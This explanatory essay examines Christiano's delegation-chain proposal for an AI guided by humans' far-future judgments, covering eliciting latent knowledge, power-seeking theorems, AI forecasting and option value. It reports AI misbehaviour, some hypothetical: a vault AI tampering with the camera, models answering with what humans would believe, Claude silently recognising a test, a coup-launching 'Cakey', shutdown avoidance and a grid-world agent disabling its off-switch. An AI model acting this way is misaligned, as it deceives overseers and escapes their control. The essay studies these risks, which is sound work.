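# Whether an AI guided by humans' far-future judgments can compete

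## An AI that defers to what humans will later judge

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to. The direct approach is to write down a goal and build a system that pursues it. But a powerful system would pursue the goal as written, including its mistakes and omissions, and people expect to keep learning for a long time about what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *indirect normativity* to a different approach, in which designers define an AI's goal by pointing to a process for working out what is good, instead of stating what is good. Human reflection is an obvious candidate for the process. The AI would then choose its actions by the *distant verdict*, the judgment that humans, or those they choose to defer to, would reach about an action after long reflection.

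An AI that defers to humans' later judgment seems to be at a disadvantage against rivals, because that judgment may be generations away and an AI with a fixed goal has no reason to wait for it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on the idea since at least 2012, replies that an AI can act effectively before it knows the judgment, by keeping people safe, gathering resources for them and asking them later. The strength of this reply depends on the details of the proposal, which Christiano has set out in two rather different versions.

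### The 2012 version

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody before him had precisely specified a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible results. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

The construction starts from a mathematical description of one person's brain. It places this person in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power. They can think for as long as they like, and the process ends when they output a number. The AI's only goal is to make that number high. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion that followed, Christiano added that the person could begin by building pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, and could simulate the AI to decide how much to reward it.

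No real AI could run this computation, but it would only need to reason about the likely output. People can infer that the person in the hypothetical would probably disapprove of torture, so an AI as capable as a human should be able to infer it too. One participant disputed this step by supposing that the designers replaced the brain scan in the definition with a cryptographic hash of the scan, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A human reader would still conclude that torture scores badly, but an AI working from the formal definition alone could not. The designers therefore cannot assume that the AI will make every inference they can. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's own understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The critic doubted that an AI without a usable model of a human would know what to ask.

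Another participant worried that an AI whose goal stays unclear until a vast computation finishes would have no moral guidance in the meantime, and might do great damage while acquiring the means to almost any end. Someone else replied, not very reassuringly, that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without wrecking it. The later version of the proposal handles this problem better because the reflection takes place in the real future of living people instead of in a hypothetical, which gives the AI a reason to protect those people from the start.

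### Asking an AI what happened

The later version appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report of December 2021 on a different problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence that leads to the footage they like best. Some sequences are beyond human understanding, and one of them may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. Yet the model could hardly have predicted that footage without taking the tampering into account, so the information people need is already somewhere inside it. Eliciting latent knowledge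 means training the model to report that information.

It is hard to train a model to report what it knows. Suppose the trainers teach it to answer questions about simple cases, in which they know what happened. A model that reports its own information will score well, but a model that answers with what it predicts a human watching the footage would believe will score equally well. The two give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and his co-authors tried a series of remedies on paper and found a counterexample to each.

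The problem remains open in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that training an AI only with feedback on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not rule out methods that look inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models into text and found signs that Claude had recognised a test without mentioning it.

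### Why honest answers are not enough

The 2021 report deals only with *narrow elicitation*, which means getting an AI to honestly answer questions that humans already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The report illustrates the boundary with a story about tiny machines in a man's brain. Alice asks the man, Bob, for the capital of France, and he answers "Paris". If a machine worked out the answer and moved his neurons to make him say it, then "he learned it at school" is plainly false, and narrow elicitation should expose that. If Alice instead asks him for a random number and the machine nudges him towards 7, "chance" is still an acceptable answer in the report, because nobody had an explanation for the 7 to begin with.

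The question "How good is this future?" lies far outside that boundary, because it has no unambiguous answer that people could check. A good answer would also depend on facts that narrow elicitation cannot convey and on ideas that nobody has had yet. To judge whether some alien form of life matters morally, for instance, people may need concepts they now lack. Even if an AI answered every narrow question honestly, its users would still not know which of two distant futures to prefer.

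Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is sufficient for deploying powerful AI safely. They compare a good future to the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. In a world that is going well, there is also no doubt about whether people are alive and healthy, so any doubt means something has already gone wrong. The AI can therefore give its users the warning they need even if it is useless on borderline cases.

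### The delegation chain

The AI still needs a way to turn answers about tomorrow into a preference about the far future. The proposed method is a *delegation chain*, in which each person picks whom to trust next, usually a near-future self, until the chain reaches someone who can judge the long-run outcome.

Suppose an AI with a single user is weighing many possible actions, each of which leads to a different predicted world. Most of these worlds contain a version of the user as she will be tomorrow. In the report's example, H₁ is the user tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and H₁′ is the user tomorrow if it does not. Today's user asks the AI about both and learns that H₁ ate but H₁′ missed a meal. Other things being equal, she would rather hand her affairs to the version that is doing well, so she picks H₁. She chooses by comparing how the two fared over 24 hours, without estimating how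 locking the door would affect the world in a thousand years.

In the full procedure she picks her favourite from everyone she could delegate to in all the worlds the AI is considering. Her choice, H₁, then picks H₂ from the same range of worlds, again by questioning the AI. Since H₁ does not exist yet, the AI has to predict what H₁ would say. H₂ picks H₃, and so on. If uₙ(p) stands for how much Hₙ would like to delegate to a person p, given honest answers about p, then every link in the chain follows one rule:

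Hₙ₊₁ = the person p with the highest uₙ(p), among all the candidates in all the worlds under consideration.

After a very large number of links, the chain ends with a delegate who understands the considerations that the user could not understand at the start. For each action the AI could take today, it predicts how much this final delegate would like that action, and it acts on that prediction.

In this simple form, the missed meal determines only who chooses the next judge, and the last judge decides whether the AI locks the door. A footnote describes a more realistic arrangement, in which every delegate scores both the candidates and what is happening in the world, so that judges and worlds are chosen together. The judge of a world should also stand outside it, as in *decoupled evaluation*, so that the AI cannot raise its score by making the people inside easy to please.

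By default, the user chooses her near-future self because she trusts people similar to her. She may prefer someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person wiser, and she may even choose a machine. Two AI systems might help her by debating which candidate deserves her trust, each supporting its case with answers that elicitation has made honest. The proposal describes one person for simplicity, but nearly the same account should hold for a firm or a neighbourhood.

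Uncertainty about the world makes several things harder. The user must pick a probability distribution over successors instead of a single one, and someone has to decide how to combine the successors' differing preferences when the next choice comes. A delegate may also find that every remaining option is poor, for example because there is no way to get food that night, and wish that the AI had acted differently earlier. The AI ought to learn from that wish in advance, but letting it do so complicates the scheme considerably. The scheme also requires answers to conditional questions, such as what the user would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can reasonably demand such answers, and find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must deal with these questions at least implicitly.

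Small mistakes could add up over a chain this long. Each person may choose a slightly worse successor than they should, until the final delegate is someone the first would have rejected. The paper accepts this risk but argues that ordinary life carries it too, since people's daily choices shape who they will be tomorrow, and any hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same series of handovers. This is a fair comparison with life before AI, but it leaves out errors in the AI's predictions. While ordinary life involves real people handing over to real successors, most of this chain consists of predictions about people who may never exist.

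The paper describes its definition as "not intended to be fully precise or to necessarily be desirable". The definition is meant to show how narrow elicitation might suffice for good outcomes, and the paper leaves the details of the design for later work.

### Four assumptions

Even as an illustration the scheme needs help from the world. Besides a solution to narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that it cannot do without:

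- **Safety is cheap.** Keeping humans safe and relatively happy is fairly easy, even while their AI carries out complex plans to acquire *flexible influence* (resources and control whose use people can decide later) and to retain *option value* (the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known).
- **Waiting is acceptable.** People can live with a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later humans to work out what is good, and until then provide only the basics as present-day morality sees them. Providing those basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources.
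- **The AI can reason about people.** It can work out the basics of what people want and how later people would answer its questions, by arguments no simpler than the report's own.
- **The people are basically reasonable.** They can think through their own situation to the same standard.

According to the paper, the assumptions about safety and waiting amount to Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The AI's reasoning has to meet only a modest standard for a system that is supposed to rival the most capable in existence. It is harder to check whether people meet the requirements placed on them, because those requirements apply to everyone in the chain, including delegates whose circumstances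 nobody can foresee.

### What "competitive" means

An aligned AI that worked but cost far more than an unaligned one would not meet the report's goal. If systems that execute incomprehensible plans prove very effective, developers will have strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy them despite the danger. The report therefore compares every proposal with an *unaligned benchmark*, the system that developers would get by training for performance alone.

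Suppose, as a deliberately silly example, that the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI were to have it bake delicious cakes, with each cake scored from 1 to 10. The benchmark is Cakey, an AI trained this way, which becomes very clever, launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. An aligned alternative would have to benefit people using all the skill and knowledge Cakey gained in training, and do so with about the same resources. The report sets fairly exact requirements for the elicitation problem. Training may take only slightly more computation than the benchmark needs, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's own. The finished model must run in similar time and reach a similar loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) on the original task.

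Those conditions compare two models on one task. The delegation scheme has to hold up in a harder contest against an *unaligned competitor*, meaning an equally capable AI that pursues long-run goals at odds with what humans want. Christiano and colleagues have this contest in mind when they say their main priority is that people who grow and learn cautiously can stay competitive and not become irrelevant. An AI is *competitive* in this wider sense if it can match an unaligned competitor of similar cost in both capability and influence gained. An AI could meet the report's standard for running time and loss and still fail the wider one. It might predict and plan as well as its rival but fall behind because it has to keep its people fed and the rival does not.

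## Acting now on a verdict nobody can yet predict

Christiano and colleagues do not expect any AI to predict in detail what the final delegate in the delegation chain will think. They argue that it hardly needs to, because people who have yet to decide what to do with the future will still want to be safe and in control of something when they decide. An AI could work for them for a long time knowing little more than that. The argument has five premises:

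1. Far-future humans would be unhappy to find themselves disempowered.
2. An unaligned competitor must itself forecast which moves bring lasting influence.
3. An equally capable aligned AI can use the same forecasts on behalf of people.
4. The aligned AI's only extra work is to model what people count as safe and how they want to change.
5. If no AI can project influence that far, an aligned AI loses nothing by not trying.

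If all five hold, waiting for the distant verdict puts the aligned AI at little competitive disadvantage. Either no AI can reason about the far future, so the aligned AI can focus on the near term, or a competitor can, and the aligned AI can use the same reasoning. Christiano and colleagues describe this as their current expectation about a very complex issue. Their conclusion depends on the aligned AI being as smart as its competitor, meeting a minimum standard in reasoning about humans, and answering questions about predicted futures honestly.

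### Three verdicts and four plans

The first premise is based on the idea that people need resources to carry out almost any decision. An invented example shows how much guidance this gives an AI that knows nothing about the decision itself.

Suppose long reflection could lead people to one of three verdicts: leave as much of nature as possible wild, create a great many digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), or spread human settlements across other planets. Meanwhile a competitor is expanding, and the AI can choose from four plans. Each score below is the percentage of all available resources that people could eventually devote to their verdict. The last plan scores zero under the wilderness verdict because nobody can restore what the AI has destroyed.

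| Plan now | Wilderness | Many digital minds | Human settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build industry on barren ground and hold the proceeds for people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Do the same, but more slowly | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leave expansion to the competitor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build as fast as possible by clearing every wild place | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The first three plans rank in the same order whichever verdict people reach, so the AI can choose among them without predicting the verdict. Clearing the wild places ranks first under two verdicts but last if people choose wilderness. If the probability of that choice is p, the plan's expected score is 80 × (1 − p), which exceeds 60 only when p is below 1/4. The AI therefore needs to estimate p to decide whether to clear the land.

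Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want the AI to look after people by present-day moral standards until people know more. Most people today would object to clearing every wild place on Earth, so the AI could rule that plan out at once. Present-day morality is less help with a workforce of a billion digital minds. People might conclude centuries later that the workers had suffered, too late to spare them. Asking the AI beforehand whether the workers would suffer would not settle it, because that question lies outside narrow elicitation. A careful AI could avoid any method that people might plausibly come to condemn, but it would then give up some speed that its competitor keeps, which is the difference between 80 and 60 in the table.

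The three verdicts may also disagree about risk. Suppose protecting wilderness takes only a tenth of all resources, while the value of settlements grows in proportion to the resources devoted to them. Offered a choice between a certain 40% of resources and an even chance of everything or nothing, people who want settlements would gamble, because the gamble yields 50% on average. People who want wilderness would take the certain 40%, which is four times what they need. Everyone prefers more resources to fewer, but the AI cannot tell from this how much to risk to get more.

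It also has to know what counts as disempowerment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of the word and thinks many of them could fall well short of catastrophe. The delegation chain lets people hand decisions to a machine if they think it wiser, and someone who does so freely has not obviously lost anything. The first premise is most convincing about people who lose control without agreeing to it. Even then, an AI could leave people powerless but perfectly content, so the premise needs decoupled evaluation as a safeguard, which removes the reward for doing that.

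### Why resources help with most goals

The idea that very different goals call for the same means is older than Christiano's proposal. Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Bostrom's 2012 version, now known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resources and survival are the usual examples.

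Thorstad divides this thesis into the claim that power would help with many goals and the claim that agents with those goals will seek it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The first premise depends only on the claim that power is useful. An aligned AI would gather resources because its designers built it to do so for people, so nobody has to show that it would otherwise seek them.

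Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They model the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function R assigns every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent could collect from state s onwards if it acted perfectly for a given R. The power of a state is then

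POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)] over possible reward functions.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

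This definition fits an AI waiting for a verdict fairly well if each possible reward function represents a possible verdict. The formula finds the best course of action for each one separately and then averages the results, as if the agent learned the verdict before acting. Power in this sense is the value of being in a good position when the verdict arrives. However, the formula assumes that the verdict arrives immediately, so it leaves out how waiting affects that value.

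Turner and colleagues compare two states by looking for a symmetry. One state's options contain a copy of another's if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every pattern of visits available from the second is also available from the first. When this holds, the state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments will favour the state with more options as will favour the other.

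The paper's main theorem applies the same reasoning to an agent that maximizes only its average reward in the long run. Suppose the agent could end up in either of two sets of long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the agent's remaining options, the agent will tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most scoring rules, including rules very different from the real game's.

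The proof covers only perfect play in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely play perfectly. They also construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Turner later became one of the sharper critics of his own results. In a May 2023 note added to an online version of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the results correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that they give a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. The theorems assume an agent that maximises its reward function. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a network, and the finished system may pursue something else.

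Others have tried to close this gap. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that the incentives probably carry over to trained agents, such as one that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis, but expects it to predict behaviour better if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

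Thorstad mainly objects to the counting. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Reassigning those values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see no real difference between those states is no longer relying on counting options.

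The same problem affects an AI trying to keep options open for people. Reassigning rewards treats a rainforest and a car park as interchangeable, so by this measure a plan that destroys one forest and makes room for two car parks increases the number of options, though people who might choose wilderness would disagree. The theorems support the ranking of the first three plans in the table, which differ only in how much of the same resources people end up with. But the AI has to know which options people would miss to judge the plan that clears the land.

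Most of these criticisms concern whether AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to show that a wide range of agents would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If he is right, an aligned AI has fewer dangerous competitors. But the competitor in the second premise is by definition already pursuing its own long-run goals, and his doubts do not show that an aligned AI would do worse against it.

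### How far ahead AI systems forecast well

The second and third premises concern forecasting. AI systems are now about as good as the best humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

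The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same live questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

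To turn forecasts into resources, an AI has to know something that other people don't, and here the record is more mixed. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given. None had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an earlier system also trailed the market, but that combining its forecasts with the price gave better predictions than the price alone.

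*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company founder who says his AI made much larger gains, turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone, so such stories are weak evidence of the typical result.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. A system can enter the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submission, and a preliminary one after about ten. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far tend to be those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but ForecastBench's timetable is consistent with this.

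Accuracy can fall noticeably within a year. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) tested predictions for 966 companies over periods from one quarter to eleven months. The average error grew with each longer period, and one model, an older type of neural network, deteriorated notably faster than the others. Revenue is a narrow subject, but this is a reason for caution about the third premise, because two AI systems that forecast equally well over a quarter may not do so over a decade.

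There is little evidence of how well even humans forecast over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, three years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether good calibration on precise, short-term questions carries over to vague, distant ones.

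To plan how to gain influence, the AI also has to predict what will happen if it makes one move instead of another, as well as what is likely to happen anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since, but were still behind the best humans.

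A forecast may also link a party's election victory to a later recession without showing that the victory would cause it, since the party may win because the economy is already doing badly. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. There is no comparable test for real-world plans.

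Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. These errors matter for any long-range plan, because the abilities of future AI systems will presumably determine much of what happens to the resources that today's systems collect.

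None of this comes close to showing that an AI could foresee lasting influence over centuries, but the third premise requires only that the aligned AI forecast about as well as its competitor. If both forecast poorly, neither gains an advantage. The second premise is probably too strong, because a competitor could gain lasting influence without forecasting the far future, by following simple rules such as securing more energy and computers each year. Christiano and colleagues expect both sides to rely on such rules, and an aligned AI can follow them too.

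Even if the two AIs can predict equally well, the aligned one may still be at a disadvantage. It has to report its forecasts honestly, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It may also have to adapt a plan that served its competitor's purposes into one that serves people. And it may learn in training to undervalue resources if its human overseers cannot see what those resources are worth.

### Copies and delegates

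Even an AI that forecasts well might struggle to model a long delegation chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that an unaligned competitor has the same problem. It gathers resources for a future copy of itself, and each copy uses them to gather more for the next. To know whether a move today is worthwhile, the competitor has to judge what the whole series of copies will do with the resources.

Neither AI needs to simulate every member of its series. The competitor can reason that any copy with a secure supply of energy and computers will be able to equip the next. The aligned AI can reason that any delegate who is safe and has her own resources will be able to choose a successor and pass those resources on. Even without knowing what the five-hundredth delegate thinks about wilderness, it can know that she would prefer not to starve.

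The comparison is inexact. A perfect copy wants what the original wants, so the competitor can predict its copies' aims from its own. But people in a delegation chain are supposed to change, and the aligned AI has to distinguish changes they would welcome from those they would not, which is the extra work in the fourth premise. Christiano and colleagues hope this is not too hard, because each judgment is local. The AI needs to know what today's people mean by "safe" and how they would like to develop, and it can leave later judgments to later people.

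The competitor has its own burden, which partly offsets this. If it builds more capable successors instead of exact copies, it has to make sure they keep its goals. That is an alignment problem much like the one humans face, and a competitor that fails to solve it may lose control of the future to its successors.

AI systems already seem to have some of the understanding that the fourth premise requires. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and explained that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. But a reply in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would behave over a long plan, and few moral questions are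 this easy. The digital workforce is a much harder test, because the AI would have to recognise that people might later object to something they accept now. The AI therefore needs to understand more than the fourth premise suggests. It has to know what people want today and also have at least a rough idea of which methods they could come to regret.

### If the far future is out of reach

Gaining influence over the distant future may be too hard for any AI. If so, Christiano and colleagues say, it does not matter that the aligned AI cannot do it. The aligned AI needs to look that far ahead only if it is competing with an unaligned AI that is doing so, and otherwise it can concentrate on near-term concerns.

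This is right about deliberate influence, but an AI can also affect the far future without meaning to. A competitor that plans only five years ahead might still destroy an ecosystem that people would have wanted a thousand years later. Protecting irreplaceable things therefore has to be a near-term concern, even if no AI can steer what happens afterwards.

The aligned AI would also have to know that its competitors cannot plan for the far future, but their abilities will probably grow gradually. A competitor that can plan ten years ahead this decade may be able to plan thirty years ahead in the next. If the aligned AI prepares for a long contest that never comes, people lose whatever they could have enjoyed with the resources it set aside, but if it wrongly rules out a contest, they may have no resources left.

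## What it means to keep human options open, and what waiting costs

Setting resources aside is worthwhile only if people will put them to better use later than they would now. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to measure that gain for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop land that development would permanently spoil. In the same year, Claude Henry described what economists now call the *irreversibility effect*, in which a rational person who expects to learn more before the next choice takes a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this on human subjects, and the results strongly supported Henry.

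### The value of an open choice

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a forest that could be cleared for farming but never restored. Nobody yet knows whether it contains valuable genetic information. Preserving it throughout is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. Keeping the forest for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely.

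A planner who has to settle the forest's later use today can expect 190 from preserving it, the average of 320 and 60, or 140 from clearing it later. A planner who can wait for the facts will preserve a valuable forest and clear a worthless one, which yields 230 on average. The difference of 40 is the option value:

option value = E[max(preserve, clear)] − max(E[preserve], E[clear])

E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this quantity is never negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always do at least as well as one who guesses. It does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher and Arrow called it *quasi-option value* because economists already used "option value" for something that does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

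Acting at once can be the best choice even when the option value is positive. Suppose clearing the forest at once were worth 200. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it, because 200 is more than 190, but a planner who allowed for learning would wait and expect 230. If clearing it at once were worth 250, both should clear it.

Delay also gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance, as the OECD chapter notes. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whatever the planner does, which Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls "independent learning". Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite case, in which people learn something new only by making an irreversible commitment. The argument for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms, but some questions about the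 far future may be similar. People may be unable to tell how good a society of digital minds would be until one exists, and by then they will have created conscious beings whom they cannot simply delete.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where a society can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions but also can't easily undo the warming that happens if it delays. An AI that waits for humans' far-future judgments faces a similar problem if its rivals permanently take resources in the meantime.

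### Choices, resources and the ability to use them

Keeping options open can mean preserving existing choices, gaining new resources, or keeping humans able to use either. Suppose a trustee manages a farm for two children. She preserves a choice they already have if she refuses to sell the woodland, and she gives them new choices if she invests the rent. But if she hides the accounts and makes herself impossible to dismiss, she controls those choices instead of the children, even if she runs the farm well.

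These aims can conflict. Selling the woodland to buy a larger farm would make the children richer but take away a choice. The Arrow–Fisher formula covers only the protection of existing choices. In it, waiting does not make the forest grow, and the planner's continued control is taken for granted.

The delegation scheme needs an AI that protects what people might want, gathers flexible influence, and leaves people able to decide. Decoupled evaluation matters here because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, manipulating people into contentment may be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy.

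### When waiting beats today's best guess

A simple model shows how much people can lose while they reflect and still do better than by acting now. They can either act now on their best guess about what is good or wait and decide later. Let p be the chance that their current guess is right, q the chance that their later decision is right, and c the share of resources that rivals gain while people wait. The resources people devote to a choice have their full value if the choice is right and no value otherwise.

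Acting now is worth p on average, and waiting is worth q(1 − c). Waiting therefore wins when

q(1 − c) > p, or equivalently c < 1 − p/q.

If today's guess has a 30% chance of being right and reflection has an 80% chance, waiting is better as long as it loses less than 62.5% of the value. If the guess has a 60% chance instead, that limit falls to 25%. If reflection is no more reliable than the guess, waiting is never better.

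The all-or-nothing payoff matters a great deal. The table keeps p at 0.3 and q at 0.8 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting wins while c is below |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5% |
| A wrong choice is worth half as much as a right one | 27.8% |
| A wrong choice is worth 90% as much as a right one | 5.1% |
| A wrong choice does harm, worth −0.2 | 78.9% |
| A tenth of all resources is enough to carry out the right choice fully | 96.3% |
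| Whoever holds more than half of the resources controls everything | 50% |
| Rivals do harm with what they gain, worth −0.5 for the whole | 38.5% |

In the second row, for example, acting now is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, while waiting is worth (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5)(1 − c) = 0.9(1 − c). The argument for patience is strongest if most mistakes would be disastrous. If almost any choice decent people made today would be nearly as good as the ideal, they should give up very little to improve on that choice. People who disagree about how bad most mistakes would be will disagree about how long to wait, even if they agree on p, q and c.

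The share c should include only the extra loss from waiting, because rivals may also take resources from people who act now. The AI that Christiano and colleagues describe keeps working while people reflect, and it may gather resources about as fast as any competitor. If it does, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, c is close to zero and waiting is better whenever q is greater than p.

People can also reconsider whether to keep waiting as they go. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the next stretch of reflection raises q by a larger percentage than it reduces their resources. A decade that raises q from 0.70 to 0.77 is worth a 5% loss of resources, but one that raises it from 0.79 to 0.80 is not. This rule works if losses are gradual. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, warns that delay sometimes means missing a key window of opportunity,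 and then even a short further wait could lose almost everything.

People also don't have to commit everything at once. If acting on today's best guess takes only a tenth of the resources, they can spend that tenth now and hold the rest, provided a wrong guess would do no lasting damage. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some standard conclusions change when a planner can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A population that insists on a steady standard of living may therefore have less reason to stay flexible.

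### Preserving what an AI could do

To build an AI that keeps options open, designers have to turn that phrase into something a computer can calculate. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent has a reward function R for its task, which its designers may have got wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ perfectly. The agent compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

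Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

New reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s), the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), expresses the penalty as a proportion of what the agent could achieve after one idle step. λ sets how cautious the agent is. The method relies on different goals having needs in common. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not on its list.

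Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that used the new reward and planned nine steps ahead did none of these. It also passed two tests for perverse behaviour, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce careful behaviour, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others.

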